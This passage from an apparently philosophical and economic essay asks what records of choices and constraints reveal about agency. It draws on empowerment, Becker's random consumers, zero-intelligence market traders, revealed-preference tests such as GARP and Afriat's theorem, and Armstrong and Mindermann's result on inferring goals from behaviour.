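Empowerment improves on a simple count of states by excluding variation that a system's actions don't affect. If the robot's motor breaks and gusts of wind push it about at random, its position still varies, but its empowerment is zero because knowing its action doesn't help to predict where it ends up.

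### The same score for different controllers

High empowerment is not necessarily a sign of agency, because the formula takes the maximum over every possible way of acting and leaves out how the system actually acts. Klyubin and colleagues ask the reader to imagine an agent with "free will" that can perform any sequence of actions. Salge and colleagues likewise describe empowerment as potential influence, which the agent may never use.

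Suppose we fit the robot with three controllers in turn. The first always stays put, the second picks its moves at random, and the third steers towards a charging point at the left end whenever the battery is low. The robot's empowerment in the middle cell is 1.58 bits with all three controllers.

Measuring the information in the robot's actions doesn't help. With a low battery, the third controller always goes left from the middle, so its action is fully predictable and carries 0 bits. The controller that always stays put also scores 0 bits, and the one that picks each action with equal probability scores 1.58.

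Averaging the robot's empowerment over the places it visits doesn't help either. If it moves at random, it spends equal time in all five cells in the long run and averages about 1.35 bits, but if it reaches the charging point and stays there, it averages only 1 bit. Salge and colleagues recognise that a robot designed to maximise empowerment won't seek out a useful place where its empowerment is low. A robot that spends all its time in the middle might be seeking empowerment, or its controller might always make it stay put.

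To calculate empowerment, we also have to say which variables are the system's actions and which are its sensor readings. For the thermostat, we could choose the heater's switch as the action and the thermometer's reading as the sensor reading. If leaving the heater on for half an hour always gives a higher reading than leaving it off, the thermostat has an empowerment of 1 bit, the same as the robot at the end of the row. This doesn't settle whether either of them is an agent.

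The Pattanaik–Xu ranking compares only sets of options, so it leaves out the selector. The shopper has 19 bundles whether she picks her favorite or lets a random number generator pick for her. Weighting the bundles by quality or diversity wouldn't change this, as long as the weights are the same in both cases.

### Do real options require an agent?

One might reply that a die has no options. It can land in six ways, but landing on a three isn't something it does. If only a being that can take an option has it, then anything with two real options must already be an agent. Sen's account of freedom fits this idea, since he wants to measure the kinds of life a person could achieve, not just the goods available to them. List's view that a menu presupposes a chooser also fits.

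This seems right as a point about the word "option", but it means we can't use the number of options to identify an agent. To say that the robot has three options, rather than three cells it could end up in, we must already know that it can choose. We can't learn this from the formula for empowerment, because it assumes a free choice of actions.

Options could still matter for something we already know to be an agent. Costella follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in arguing that people can express themselves through a choice only if they could have chosen something else. Choosing a present for a partner shows what someone cares about, unless somebody forced them to buy it. This is a good reason to think a person needs more than one option to exercise agency in this way. It doesn't follow that someone with 19 options is more of an agent than someone with two, or that a person stops being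 an agent when only one option is left.

Board games show the difference between having more options and being more of an agent. Klyubin and colleagues mention that strategy in Othello improved when players discovered the value of "mobility", the number of moves open to a player, because more moves generally mean a better position. But in chess, a grandmaster playing White has 20 legal first moves, and so does a program that picks its moves at random. If the program happens to give check and leaves her only one legal reply, she has nothing to decide on that turn, while the program may have 30 moves to pick from on its next.

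## When do constraints explain behaviour without a rational chooser?

In some markets, people who choose at random buy the same amounts on average as people who choose carefully, because the constraints largely determine those amounts. This is not true of chess, where a program that picks its moves at random plays nothing like a grandmaster.

The economist Gary Becker made this argument in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962). Economists usually explain the law of demand, that people buy less of a good when its price rises, by assuming that consumers maximise utility. Becker derived it without that assumption. *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) describes the two extreme types of consumer he considered. Impulsive consumers pick at random from what they can afford, while inert consumers try to keep buying what they bought before.

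### Becker's random consumer

Suppose a consumer has 120 to spend on onions, which cost 2 a kilo, and other goods, which cost 1 a unit. If she spends all her money and buys x kilos of onions, she gets 120 − 2x units of other goods, so x can be anything from 0 to 60. An impulsive consumer picks a point on this budget line at random, with every point equally likely. A large group of such consumers will buy an average of about 30 kilos each.

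If the price of onions rises to 3, the most anyone can buy is 40 kilos, and the average purchase falls to 20. The average falls because the higher price has removed the bundles that contained the most onions, not because anyone has decided to eat fewer.

Part of this fall occurs because the price rise makes everyone poorer. Becker also considered what happens if consumers get enough extra income to afford the old average purchase. That purchase, 30 kilos of onions and 60 units of other goods, now costs 150. With 150 to spend, a consumer can buy up to 50 kilos of onions, so consumers who choose at random buy 25 on average. Average demand still falls, from 30 kilos to 25.

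Inert consumers respond less, but in the same direction. With an income of 150, anyone who used to buy up to 30 kilos of onions can still afford the same basket. Someone who used to buy 60 kilos can't afford theirs, because the most they can now buy is 50. If the old purchases were spread evenly from 0 to 60 kilos, and everyone who can keeps buying the same amount of onions, the average still falls by almost a kilo because those who bought more than 50 have to cut back.

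### A maximiser with the same demand

Now consider a consumer who maximises √(xy), where y is her quantity of other goods. If onions cost p a kilo, y = 120 − px, so she wants x(120 − px) to be as large as possible. This product is zero when x is 0 and when x is 120/p, and its graph is a symmetrical hump, so the peak lies halfway between them:

x = 60/p

She buys 30 kilos at a price of 2 and 20 kilos at a price of 3. At every price, she buys exactly what the random consumers buy on average, so we can't tell from average demand which kind of consumer we are observing.

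Peck (2006) gives a more general result. If consumers who choose at random spend an average fraction α of their income I on a good with price p, their average demand is αI/p, the same as that of a consumer with a Cobb–Douglas utility function, which is a standard type. For both Becker's consumers and the maximiser of √(xy), α is one half. Only the average fraction matters, so people who toss a coin to spend either everything or nothing on onions also buy an average of 30 kilos at the lower price and 20 at the higher one.

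We can learn something about how people choose from average demand. In this example, the evenly random consumer and the maximiser of √(xy) both spend an average of 60 on onions at either price. If real consumers spent 60 at the lower price but only 40 at the higher one, we could reject both models. But we could then fit the data with different tastes or a different random rule, so we still wouldn't know whether preferences explained the purchases.

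The random consumers are also worse off than the maximisers if they want to maximise √(xy) but choose badly. Their average utility is about 79% of the maximisers', as if each had optimised with an income of 94 instead of 120. Sundstrom (2014) makes a related point about Becker's remark that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". The market is rational in the sense that demand falls as price rises, but this doesn't imply that goods are allocated efficiently.

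### Should economists drop the rational consumer?

Becker meant to defend standard economics, but his argument can also support its critics. Milton Friedman had argued that economists should judge assumptions by the predictions they yield, not by their realism. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer apply this standard to Becker's result. If random consumers generate the same law of demand, rationality is an unnecessary restriction, and economists lose their usual argument that markets are optimal. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) agrees that it would be odd to retain an assumption because it is superfluous.

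This is a good objection to citing the law of demand as evidence of rationality. It is a weaker reason to drop rationality altogether, because a theory of maximising consumers also predicts individual behaviour, which a theory of random consumers gets wrong if people's choices are consistent. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* finds several weaknesses in the defence of rational choice as a useful fiction, on which people merely behave as if they maximised.

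Israel Kirzner, an economist of the Austrian school, thought that Becker hadn't eliminated rationality. According to the introduction to a later edition of Kirzner's *The Economic Point of View* (1960), which reprints the debate, he replied that Becker's consumers implicitly pursue objectives. Kirzner also pointed out that Becker takes prices as given. *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois, 2009) likewise describes the consumers as price takers. Random buyers may respond to a price of 3, but someone has to set that price, and Kirzner thought this required people who revise plans that fail.

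### Markets with random traders

Gode and Sunder (1993) tested whether a market needs rational traders by replacing people with programs that make random offers. They used a *double auction*, in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets or exceeds an asking price.

*The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes the course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University that led to the experiment. In one market, six students acted as buyers and six as sellers. Each knew only their own values or costs. One seller, for example, could supply a first unit at a cost of 34 and a second at 46. Economic theory predicted a price between 82 and 86, where supply equals demand, and prices soon settled in the low eighties. The students then wrote programs to trade for them. These programs differed greatly from one another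 and from the students' own way of trading. In the programs' market, prices started near 100 and fluctuated more, but also settled in the predicted range.

Gode and Sunder's students wanted to compete against a program written by their teachers, so Gode and Sunder wrote one with a single line of code. They later called it a "zero-intelligence" trader. A seller asks for a random price between its cost and 200, and a buyer bids a random price between zero and the good's value to it. The traders have no memory and don't learn. Their only restriction is that they can't make an offer that would lose them money if accepted.

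The experimenters measured *allocative efficiency*, the total gain from trade as a percentage of the largest possible gain. Suppose three buyers value a good at 100, 80 and 40, and three sellers can supply it at costs of 20, 50 and 90. The total gain is largest, at 180 − 70 = 110, when the first two buyers buy from the first two sellers. If all three buyers buy, the gain is only 220 − 160 = 60, an efficiency of 55%, whoever trades with whom, because prices only move money between traders. Random traders who may accept losses will reach this outcome if trading goes on long enough. The rule against losses makes it less likely, because the third buyer can never bid more than 40 and so can trade only with the cheapest seller.

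Efficiency was about 99% with human traders, almost the same with random traders who obeyed the rule, and lower with random traders who did not have to obey it. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure and not from the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning. Sunder recalls that they spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result.

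A simple auction shows how the rules can help traders who don't try to do well. A seller has one item that costs her nothing. One buyer values it at 1, and a very large number of others value it at v, which is less than 1. Each bids a random amount up to their own value, and the highest bidder gets the item. With so many other bidders, one of them will almost certainly bid very close to v, so the first buyer loses with probability v. The total gain is then smaller by 1 − v. The expected loss is

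v(1 − v)

which is never more than a quarter, the figure when v is one half. If v is small, the wrong buyer rarely wins, and if v is close to 1, it hardly matters who wins. Expected efficiency is therefore at least 75%, which is the lower bound Sunder reports for this type of sale. In a double auction with repeated rounds, the bound rises to 81%, but if the auction stops after one round it is only 50%, because a random bid and a random ask often fail to meet.

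### Do the prices converge?

High efficiency doesn't guarantee that the average price is close to equilibrium. Cliff and Bruten (1997) show in *Zero is Not Enough* that when supply and demand are asymmetric, the average price among random traders can differ significantly from the equilibrium price. They could predict the size of the difference from probabilities alone, before running the market.

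For example, suppose every seller has a cost of 50, every buyer values the good at 100, and there is more for sale than the buyers want. Competition should then push the price down to 50. But random sellers ask for anything from 50 to 200, and random buyers bid anything from 0 to 100. If one buyer and one seller each make a single offer and the offers meet, the average ask is about 67 and the average bid about 83, so the price will usually be well above 50. Yet every trade still produces the full gain of 50, so the market is 100% efficient once each buyer has bought a unit.

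Cliff and Bruten therefore introduced "zero-intelligence-plus" traders, which add elementary machine learning to random offers. Their results were significantly closer to those of human traders. A later simulation study, *Minimal Intelligence Agents in Double Auction Markets with Speculators*, found that such traders still brought prices to equilibrium when speculators took part, although efficiency fell as their number rose.

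In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat deny that prices converge even in Gode and Sunder's own simulations. The median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 with constrained random traders and 1.70 with people. It was 1.74 in a model whose traders estimate from past offers how likely others are to accept a price, then choose the price with the best expected gain. So a market's overall record can contain evidence about how the traders choose, if we look at the path of prices as well as the total gain.

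### Is avoiding losses a constraint or a choice?

Gode and Sunder call the rule against losses a budget constraint and treat it as part of the market's discipline. Gjerstad and Shachat reply that it is a rule about how traders behave. A market can stop a buyer from bidding money she doesn't have. But if she has 150 and values the good at 100, nothing in the market stops her from paying 120, and the organisers don't know that she values it at 100. If she refuses to pay more than 100, she is acting on her own interests.

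In effect, Gode and Sunder put the rule in Elster's first filter, with the constraints, while Gjerstad and Shachat put it in the second. Sunder would reply that the rule is so weak that it is almost indistinguishable from the budget limits a market imposes. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* supports the critics' view, arguing that the random traders improve their utility without maximising it.

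Gjerstad and Shachat seem right about the buyer, since the limit on her bids depends on what the good is worth to her, not on what she can pay. They also cite a proof by Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter (1975) that, in a broad class of economies, people who propose trades at random eventually reach an allocation in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. The result depends on people never proposing a trade that would make them worse off.

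But a trader can follow this rule without deliberating. The programs in the experiment only draw random numbers within a limit, and they obey the limit because Gode and Sunder wrote it into them. The experiment shows that a market can be efficient when offers depend on values and costs in this minimal way. It doesn't show that the market would be efficient whatever its traders did, or that the traders understand what a loss is.

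### Firms with a single exit

The philosopher of economics Spiro Latsis made a similar claim about firms in *Situational Determinism in Economics* (1972). He held that a firm under perfect competition faces a "single exit", so we can work out what it will do from its situation without studying how its managers decide. A firm with only a few rivals has more than one reasonable course of action, so its decision-making matters.

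Suppose a bakery can sell as many cakes as it likes at the market price of 10, but none at a higher price. Making q cakes a day costs 500 + q²/20. Its daily profit is

10q − 500 − q²/20 = −(q − 100)²/20

The bakery breaks even at 100 cakes and loses money at any other output. It loses 5 a day if it makes 90 cakes and 20 if it makes 120. To stay in business without losses, it must make exactly 100, whether its owner calculates, copies a neighbour or follows her grandmother's advice.

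If the price rises to 12, she makes a profit with anything from 54 to 186 cakes. Her best output is 120, for a profit of 220, but she no longer needs to find it to survive. Seeing her make 120 cakes at this price is some evidence that she aims at profit, whereas seeing her make 100 at a price of 10 is not.

Debra Satz and John Ferejohn argue in *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994) that rational-choice explanations work best where external structure severely limits what people can do. The theory of the firm is therefore more successful than the theory of the consumer, because a firm that ignores profit loses out to competitors, while a shopper who buys a bundle she likes less faces no comparable penalty. On this view, rational-choice theory can succeed without describing anyone's psychology accurately.

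Arguably, these models still contain something that responds to profit or loss. The bakery's opportunity set has more than one member, since the owner can make 90 cakes tomorrow and lose 5. Like Elster's parking fine, the loss makes an option worse without removing it. There is a "single exit" only if we assume that someone wants to avoid losses.

Market selection can partly explain behaviour without a rational chooser. According to Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms with positive profits tend to survive, even if they owe their profits to luck or imitation. Suppose a thousand bakers choose their outputs at random, and those who lose money eventually close. If the price is 10, the survivors will all be making about 100 cakes, though none ever adjusted their output. Becker similarly explained supply by saying that a higher price makes more ways of producing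 a good profitable, and that firms can't run at a loss forever.

This removes the need for a baker who responds to losses, but someone else may still have to respond to them. A lender who never minded losing money could keep every bakery open. *Of Microfoundations* holds that the constraints are facts about institutions, but accepts that institutions have to work through what individuals do. Elster's objection to the structuralists applies here too, since explaining a firm's output by its situation may only move the choosers outside the firm.

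### What individual purchases can add

A fall in average demand when a price rises is mainly evidence about the opportunity set. The same is true of high efficiency in a double auction and a competitive firm's break-even output, provided something prevents or penalises losses. To learn how consumers choose, we need to know what individuals buy.

In the onion example, a consumer who chooses at random has a one-in-three chance of buying more after the price rises from 2 to 3, although the average purchase in a large group will almost always fall. Peck (2018) suggests that students simulate this on a spreadsheet, where they can see that the law of demand holds for the market but not for every individual.

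But a single survey of individuals isn't enough to tell maximisers from random consumers. Suppose each maximiser always spends a fixed fraction of income on onions, depending on how much they like them, and these fractions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At any one price, their purchases have the same distribution as those of the random consumers.

| | Average at prices 2 and 3 | Purchases at price 2 | Share who buy more after the rise |
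|---|---|---|---|
| Random consumers | 30 and 20 | spread evenly from 0 to 60 | one third |
| Maximisers with the same tastes | 30 and 20 | all 30 | none |
| Maximisers with varied tastes | 30 and 20 | spread evenly from 0 to 60 | none |

We can distinguish all three groups only by following the same people from one price to the other. *Becker random behavior* surveys six experiments on individual demand that use Becker's random consumer as the alternative to rational choice. Even this kind of evidence depends on tastes being stable, because if a maximiser's favourite fraction changes at random every week, her purchases will be exactly as erratic as those of someone who picks her basket by chance.

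## What can a record of choices show about the chooser?

A single choice shows very little about whether someone has a stable ranking of her options. If she takes the apple from a bowl that also holds a banana and a coconut, her choice fits every ranking with the apple at the top. Her choices test whether she has a stable ranking only when the same options appear in several different sets.

The basic test is the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) states it for any kind of menu: someone who takes x and rejects y when both are available never takes y from a set that contains x. She breaks this rule if she takes the apple from the full bowl and then the banana from a bowl with only an apple and a banana.

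Some conflicts appear only across three or more choices. Suppose she takes the apple over the banana, the banana over the coconut and the coconut over the apple. Any two of these choices are consistent, but no ranking fits all three. The *strong axiom of revealed preference* also rules out such cycles.

### Afriat's theorem

Suppose a buyer chooses amounts of two goods. When the prices are 2 and 1, she buys four units of the first good and one of the second, written (4, 1). When the prices are 1 and 2, she buys (1, 4).

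| | Cost of (4, 1) | Cost of (1, 4) | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices 2 and 1 | 9 | 6 | (4, 1) |
| Prices 1 and 2 | 6 | 9 | (1, 4) |

Each time, the other bundle was cheaper. If she always prefers more of both goods, her first purchase implies that she ranks (4, 1) above (1, 4), because she could have had (1, 4) with 3 left over to buy more. Her second purchase implies the reverse, so no single ranking fits both purchases.

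The assumption that she prefers more is essential. Without it, a constant utility function fits every possible record, because a buyer who is indifferent between all bundles never makes a mistake (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*).

Economists usually test purchases against the *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP). One bundle is *revealed preferred* to a second if the buyer chose the first when the second cost no more, and *strictly* revealed preferred if the second cost less. Purchases violate GARP if they contain a chain of bundles in which each is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first.

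Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record of prices and purchases satisfies GARP exactly when it fits some utility function that increases with the amount of each good. This function can always be chosen to be continuous and concave (roughly, a mixture of two bundles is worth at least the average of the two). So no such record can refute concavity without also refuting utility maximisation.

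The proof also shows how to construct a utility function. Suppose the buyer had bought (1, 4) at prices 2 and 1, and (4, 1) at prices 1 and 2, spending 6 each time. The other bundle would have cost 9, so her choices satisfy GARP. If x and y are the amounts of the two goods, one function that fits is

U(x, y) = min(2x + y, x + 2y)

This sets each bundle's utility to the lower of its costs at the two pairs of prices. Each bundle she bought has a utility of 6, and nothing else she could have bought for 6 has a higher utility, because a bundle's utility never exceeds its cost.

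But √x + √y also fits her purchases, and the two functions rank some other bundles differently. The first ranks (2, 2) and (1, 4) equally, while the second ranks (1, 4) higher, at 3 against about 2.83. Afriat's theorem therefore shows that some utility function fits her purchases, but it doesn't identify which one is hers.

The record also doesn't show what kind of problem the buyer was solving. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability* (2024) proves that GARP is also the exact test for whether a buyer minimises the cost of reaching a given level of utility. A buyer who gets the most utility from a fixed budget and one who reaches a fixed level of utility at the lowest cost can therefore leave the same record.

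### How often would random choices fail?

A record that fits a ranking is impressive only if it could easily have failed to fit one. With three fruits and no ties, a chooser can pick either fruit from each of the three pairs and any of the three from the full bowl, which makes 24 possible records. Only six of them fit a ranking, so someone who picked at random would fail 75% of the time. With four fruits, only 24 of 20,736 possible records fit a ranking, or one in 864.

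Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, applied the same idea to purchases. He measured a test's *power* by how often Becker's random consumer would fail it. Suppose our buyer has 9 to spend at each pair of prices and picks a random point on each budget line. The lines cross at (3, 3), and her two purchases conflict only if each falls on the third of its line that she could also afford at the other prices. She therefore fails the test only one time in nine.

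If she has 20 to spend at the second pair of prices, the budget lines don't cross and she can't fail the test. This is a problem for studies that use annual data, because incomes tend to grow while relative prices stay fairly stable.

*The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) compares two experiments. In one, people divided money between themselves and a partner at various rates of exchange. Random choices would violate GARP 75% of the time, but only 9% of participants violated it. In the other, people traded the size of a prize against the probability of winning it. Random choices would violate GARP 91% of the time, and 44% of participants violated it.

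In *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, Beatty and Crawford (2011) ask whether a pass is a success for economic theory or a sign that almost any choices would pass. They subtract the pass rate of random choices from the pass rate of real ones. By this measure, the experiment on sharing money scores 0.91 − 0.25 = 0.66, and the one on gambles scores 0.56 − 0.09 = 0.47.

A weakness of Bronars's comparison is that people who aren't maximising anything may still choose nothing like a random consumer. Suppose our buyer has 9 to spend each time and mechanically spends two thirds of it on whichever good is cheaper. She buys (1.5, 6) and then (6, 1.5), and she passes the test.

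We must also decide how much inconsistency to allow. A common measure, the *critical cost efficiency index*, is one minus the smallest fraction of spending that a buyer must be allowed to waste to count as maximising. The buyer who took (4, 1) and then (1, 4) has an index of two thirds, because each time she spent 9 when 6 would have bought the other bundle. According to Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, economists don't agree on how high the index must be. Hal Varian suggested 0.95 but admitted that his reasons were mainly sentimental.

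Sippel argues in *A Note on the Power of Revealed Preference Tests with Afriat Inefficiency* that tests that allow a little inefficiency have no power against purely random demand. This seems too strong as a general claim, because in the two experiments that Andreoni and colleagues discuss, random choices would fall below an efficiency of 0.95 in 59% and 80% of cases.

Cherchye and colleagues avoid a fixed cut-off by assuming that a consumer chooses at random until her record suggests otherwise. They keep her budgets fixed, shuffle the proportions in which she bought the goods, and check whether her real record is more consistent than the shuffled ones. Our inconsistent buyer does badly on this test because, with her proportions swapped, she would buy (1.5, 6) and (6, 1.5), which is perfectly consistent.

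### The ball on the slope

All these tests check whether a record looks random, but something can be non-random without being an agent. One example is a ball on an even slope with five marks and two movable stops. We can place the stops at two different marks in ten ways, and each time the ball rolls down to the lowest mark they allow.

If we treat the permitted marks as a menu and the resting place as a choice, the ball satisfies the weak axiom. Whenever it settles at x with y available, x is lower than y, so it never settles at y when x is available. It also satisfies the strong axiom, and minus its height serves as a utility function.

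The test is good at ruling out random choice here, since random picks from the same ten menus would fit a ranking only 42 times in 34,560, or about once in 823. But the ball passes every time, and it would still pass if we added more marks to make the test better at ruling out dice.

If we accept the result and call the ball an agent that prefers low ground, then a stretched spring that returns to its resting length would also be an agent, and so would almost every other physical system.

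List would object to the word "menu". He says that the moon and the weather have no options because their states just evolve over time, and the same seems true of the ball. He also thinks we have reason to believe that people have options, because we can't explain much of what they do otherwise. Gravity and the position of the stops, however, fully explain where the ball settles. This is a plausible way to distinguish the ball from a person, but it relies on what we know about gravity. The record would look the same if a person moved the ball by hand and always put it as low as she could. To tell these cases apart, we might have to change what the mover stands to gain instead of only moving the stops.

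### Agents who fail the test

People often fail these tests but are clearly agents, so failing doesn't show that a chooser isn't one. Andreoni and colleagues report that 57% of participants in one experiment violated GARP when choosing among eight goods, although few of the violations were severe. Second graders were relatively inconsistent when choosing between chips and juice, while sixth graders were about as consistent as college students.

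The results don't closely match ordinary judgments about competence either. Almost all the residents of a psychiatric hospital who spent tokens at its shop chose consistently, and even very drunk participants in another study were fairly consistent.

A person can violate the weak axiom and still choose sensibly. Sen describes someone at a dinner who can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing. She takes nothing, to be polite, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. Adding a second apple reverses her choice between an apple and nothing, which the axiom forbids.

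In other cases, the menu gives the chooser information about the options. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a customer orders fish when a restaurant offers only steak and fish, but orders steak when he learns that it also serves snails and frog's legs. He doesn't want either new dish, but he thinks only good restaurants serve them, and he trusts a good restaurant to cook a steak well.

Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. The apple example supports his conclusion. If the guest had no idea of politeness and had no reason for taking nothing, her record would be identical but much harder to make sense of.

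### Redescribing the options

A natural reply is that taking an apple is a different option in each case. When the basket holds one apple, the guest can "take the last apple", and when it holds two, she can "take an apple and leave one". Described this way, her choices fit a single ranking, with taking an apple and leaving one first, taking nothing second, and taking the last apple third.

But the same trick can make any record of choices consistent. We can always include the whole menu in the description of each option, so that no option appears on two menus. "The bundle (4, 1) at prices 2 and 1" then differs from "the bundle (4, 1) at prices 1 and 2", and our buyer's choices no longer count as inconsistent.

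We can measure what this costs by returning to the three fruits.

| What makes two options different | Records that pass, out of 24 | Random choices that fail |
|---|---|---|
| The fruit | 6 | 75% |
| The fruit and the number of fruits in the bowl | 18 | 25% |
| The fruit and the whole menu | 24 | 0% |

Under the middle description, a choice from the full bowl can't conflict with a choice from a pair, but the choices from the three pairs can form a cycle. A chooser can still fail the test because the description ignores some differences between menus.

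To limit redescription, Bhattacharyya and colleagues ask when choosing an option from one menu is indistinguishable from choosing it from another. The polite guest cares only whether the fruit is the last of its kind, so taking an apple from a basket of two counts as the same option as taking one from a basket of five. If she took an apple from the basket of two but nothing from the basket of five, her choices would be inconsistent.

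*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) keeps the options the same and adds a list of choices that a norm forbids. The chosen option then has to be at least as good as every permitted option, but it need not be as good as the forbidden ones. If the norm forbids taking the last apple, a guest who takes nothing may still prefer the apple.

This also gives us a test again, provided we state the norm in advance. Otherwise we could invent a norm that forbids everything she didn't choose, and every record would pass. Bossert and Suzumura allow almost any list of forbidden choices, as long as each menu keeps at least one permitted option, but they don't claim that every list is reasonable.

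The philosopher John Broome proposes a more general limit, under which two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Politeness might justify treating the last apple as a different outcome from an apple with others beside it, but it is harder to see why anyone should care whether an apple lay next to a banana or a coconut.

These limits seem sensible, but none of them comes from the record. To set them, we must already have a view about which features matter to the chooser, which norms she follows or what it is rational to care about. Bhattacharyya and colleagues draw the same conclusion about their own framework. They think that it can remove the apparent inconsistency, but that Sen's basic point still holds.

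### Separating goals from planning

So far we have assumed that the chooser pursues her goal well, and asked what the goal could be. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption because people often pursue their goals badly. They studied whether software could learn what people want by watching them.

They describe a person by a *reward function*, R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a *planner*, p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and errors. The person's *policy*, π, states what they do in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if

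p(R) = π

An observer who knows a chooser's policy π completely still can't determine from it both the chooser's reward function and the planner that turns that reward function into π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof is trivial, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π.

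Consider a father who loses every game of chess he plays with his daughter. He may want to win and play badly, or he may want her to win and be good at losing convincingly. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe three odd kinds of pair that fit any behaviour whatever:

| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| None, since every action has a value of zero | Makes exactly the moves he makes, whatever the goal |
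| Each move he makes is worth 1, and every other move 0 | Picks the move with the highest immediate value |
| Each move he makes is worth −1, and every other move 0 | Picks the move with the lowest immediate value |

The first of these bears directly on whether something is an agent, because it gives the father no goal. The ball on the slope can likewise be described as having a goal of getting low and a good planner, a goal of getting high and a terrible planner, or no goal. More observations wouldn't help, because the result holds even for someone who already knows what the system does in every situation.

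### Why simplicity doesn't help

These explanations look contrived, but a preference for simpler ones gives little reason to reject them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any compatible pair is enough to generate the policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. We can build each of the three odd pairs from the policy with only a little extra code, so they are close to the simplest explanations possible.

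If the father wants to win and has a planner p, his moves also fit the goal of losing, paired with a planner that reverses any goal it receives and then applies p. The two reversals add little more than two minus signs to the program.

Both results depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which the explanation we favour has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the odd ones. It would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number influences what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less influence on what they will pay for wine. Even if this argument fails, the reasonable explanation would at best tie with the odd ones for simplicity, and the reversed goal would still be about as simple as the original.

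A planner that ignores its goal doesn't seem to be a real planner, so we could require planners to respond to their goals. This would exclude the first odd pair, but not the reversing planner, which does respond to its goal. To apply the requirement to a real system, we would also have to know what the system would do with a different goal, which isn't part of its policy.

### Adding assumptions about the planner

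Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which observation alone can't supply. Many researchers assume that people are *noisily rational*, so that the probability of an action is proportional to e to the power of its value. If someone takes an apple over a banana 73% of the time, this assumption implies that the apple is worth 1 more to her than the banana, since e/(e + 1) is about 0.73. If we instead assumed that she noisily picks what she likes least, the apple would be worth 1 less. If we assumed that she acts purely from habit, we would learn nothing about its value.

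Models of noisy rationality treat errors as random, but people's errors are often systematic. If someone repeatedly makes the same mistake, a researcher using such a model would infer that she wants the result. Owain Evans and colleagues therefore include particular biases in the planner, such as short-sightedness and overweighting immediate rewards, and estimate these together with the person's preferences. A later approach learns the planner itself, but this requires assuming that the planner is close to noisily rational and training it on examples.

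Another proposal treats apparent biases as a good use of limited thinking time in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes human goals roughly match evolution's "goals", an assumption they consider clearly false.

People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. That would explain why most people who watched the father lose on purpose would soon guess what he was doing. We have less reason to trust our guesses about a flock of birds or a parliament, because we can't assume that its planner, if it has one, works anything like ours.

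## Can an agent be rewritten as a constraint, and a constraint as an agent?

In the last two sections, the hard part was finding out how something chooses. But even when we know that two people are both choosing well, we can often replace one of them in the description with a constraint, without changing anything for the other. We can also turn a constraint into an extra player.

### A rival who becomes part of the demand curve

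Suppose two people own springs and can bottle the water at no cost. If the first sells q1 units and the second sells q2, the price is 12 − q1 − q2. The first owner, the leader, chooses q1. The second, the follower, sees q1 and then chooses q2.

The follower earns q2(12 − q1 − q2). This is zero when he sells nothing and when he sells 12 − q1, so his profit peaks halfway between them:

q2 = (12 − q1)/2

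If the leader knows that he will reply in this way, she can work out the price she will get for any quantity:

12 − q1 − (12 − q1)/2 = 6 − q1/2

Her profit is therefore q1(6 − q1/2), which is zero when q1 is 0 or 12 and highest when q1 is 6. She sells 6 units, he sells 3, and the price is 3, so she earns 18 and he earns 9.

Now consider a monopolist with no rival, whose customers will pay 6 − q/2 when she sells q units.

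| Quantity she sells | Follower's reply | Leader's price | Monopolist's price | Her profit in either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |

The leader and the monopolist have the same problem and the same solution. The leader's rival is now part of her opportunity set, as a demand curve that starts lower and is flatter. A tax could have the same effect. If a monopolist's customers will pay 12 − q per unit, but the government takes half her revenue, she keeps 6 − q/2 per unit and again sells 6.

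The three situations are identical only for her. The leader's customers get 9 units of water, while the monopolist's get 6, and the follower's profit of 9 has no counterpart in the monopolist's market. Once the leader has sold 6 units, the follower also faces a price of 6 − q2, just as a monopolist might, and she has become part of his demand curve. Elster's point that one party's constraint may be another's action therefore applies in both directions here.

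### Replacing a follower with equations

The same substitution works for many other problems. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) describes a *bilevel program* as an optimisation problem with a second one nested in its constraints. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader solves the outer problem and a follower solves the inner one.

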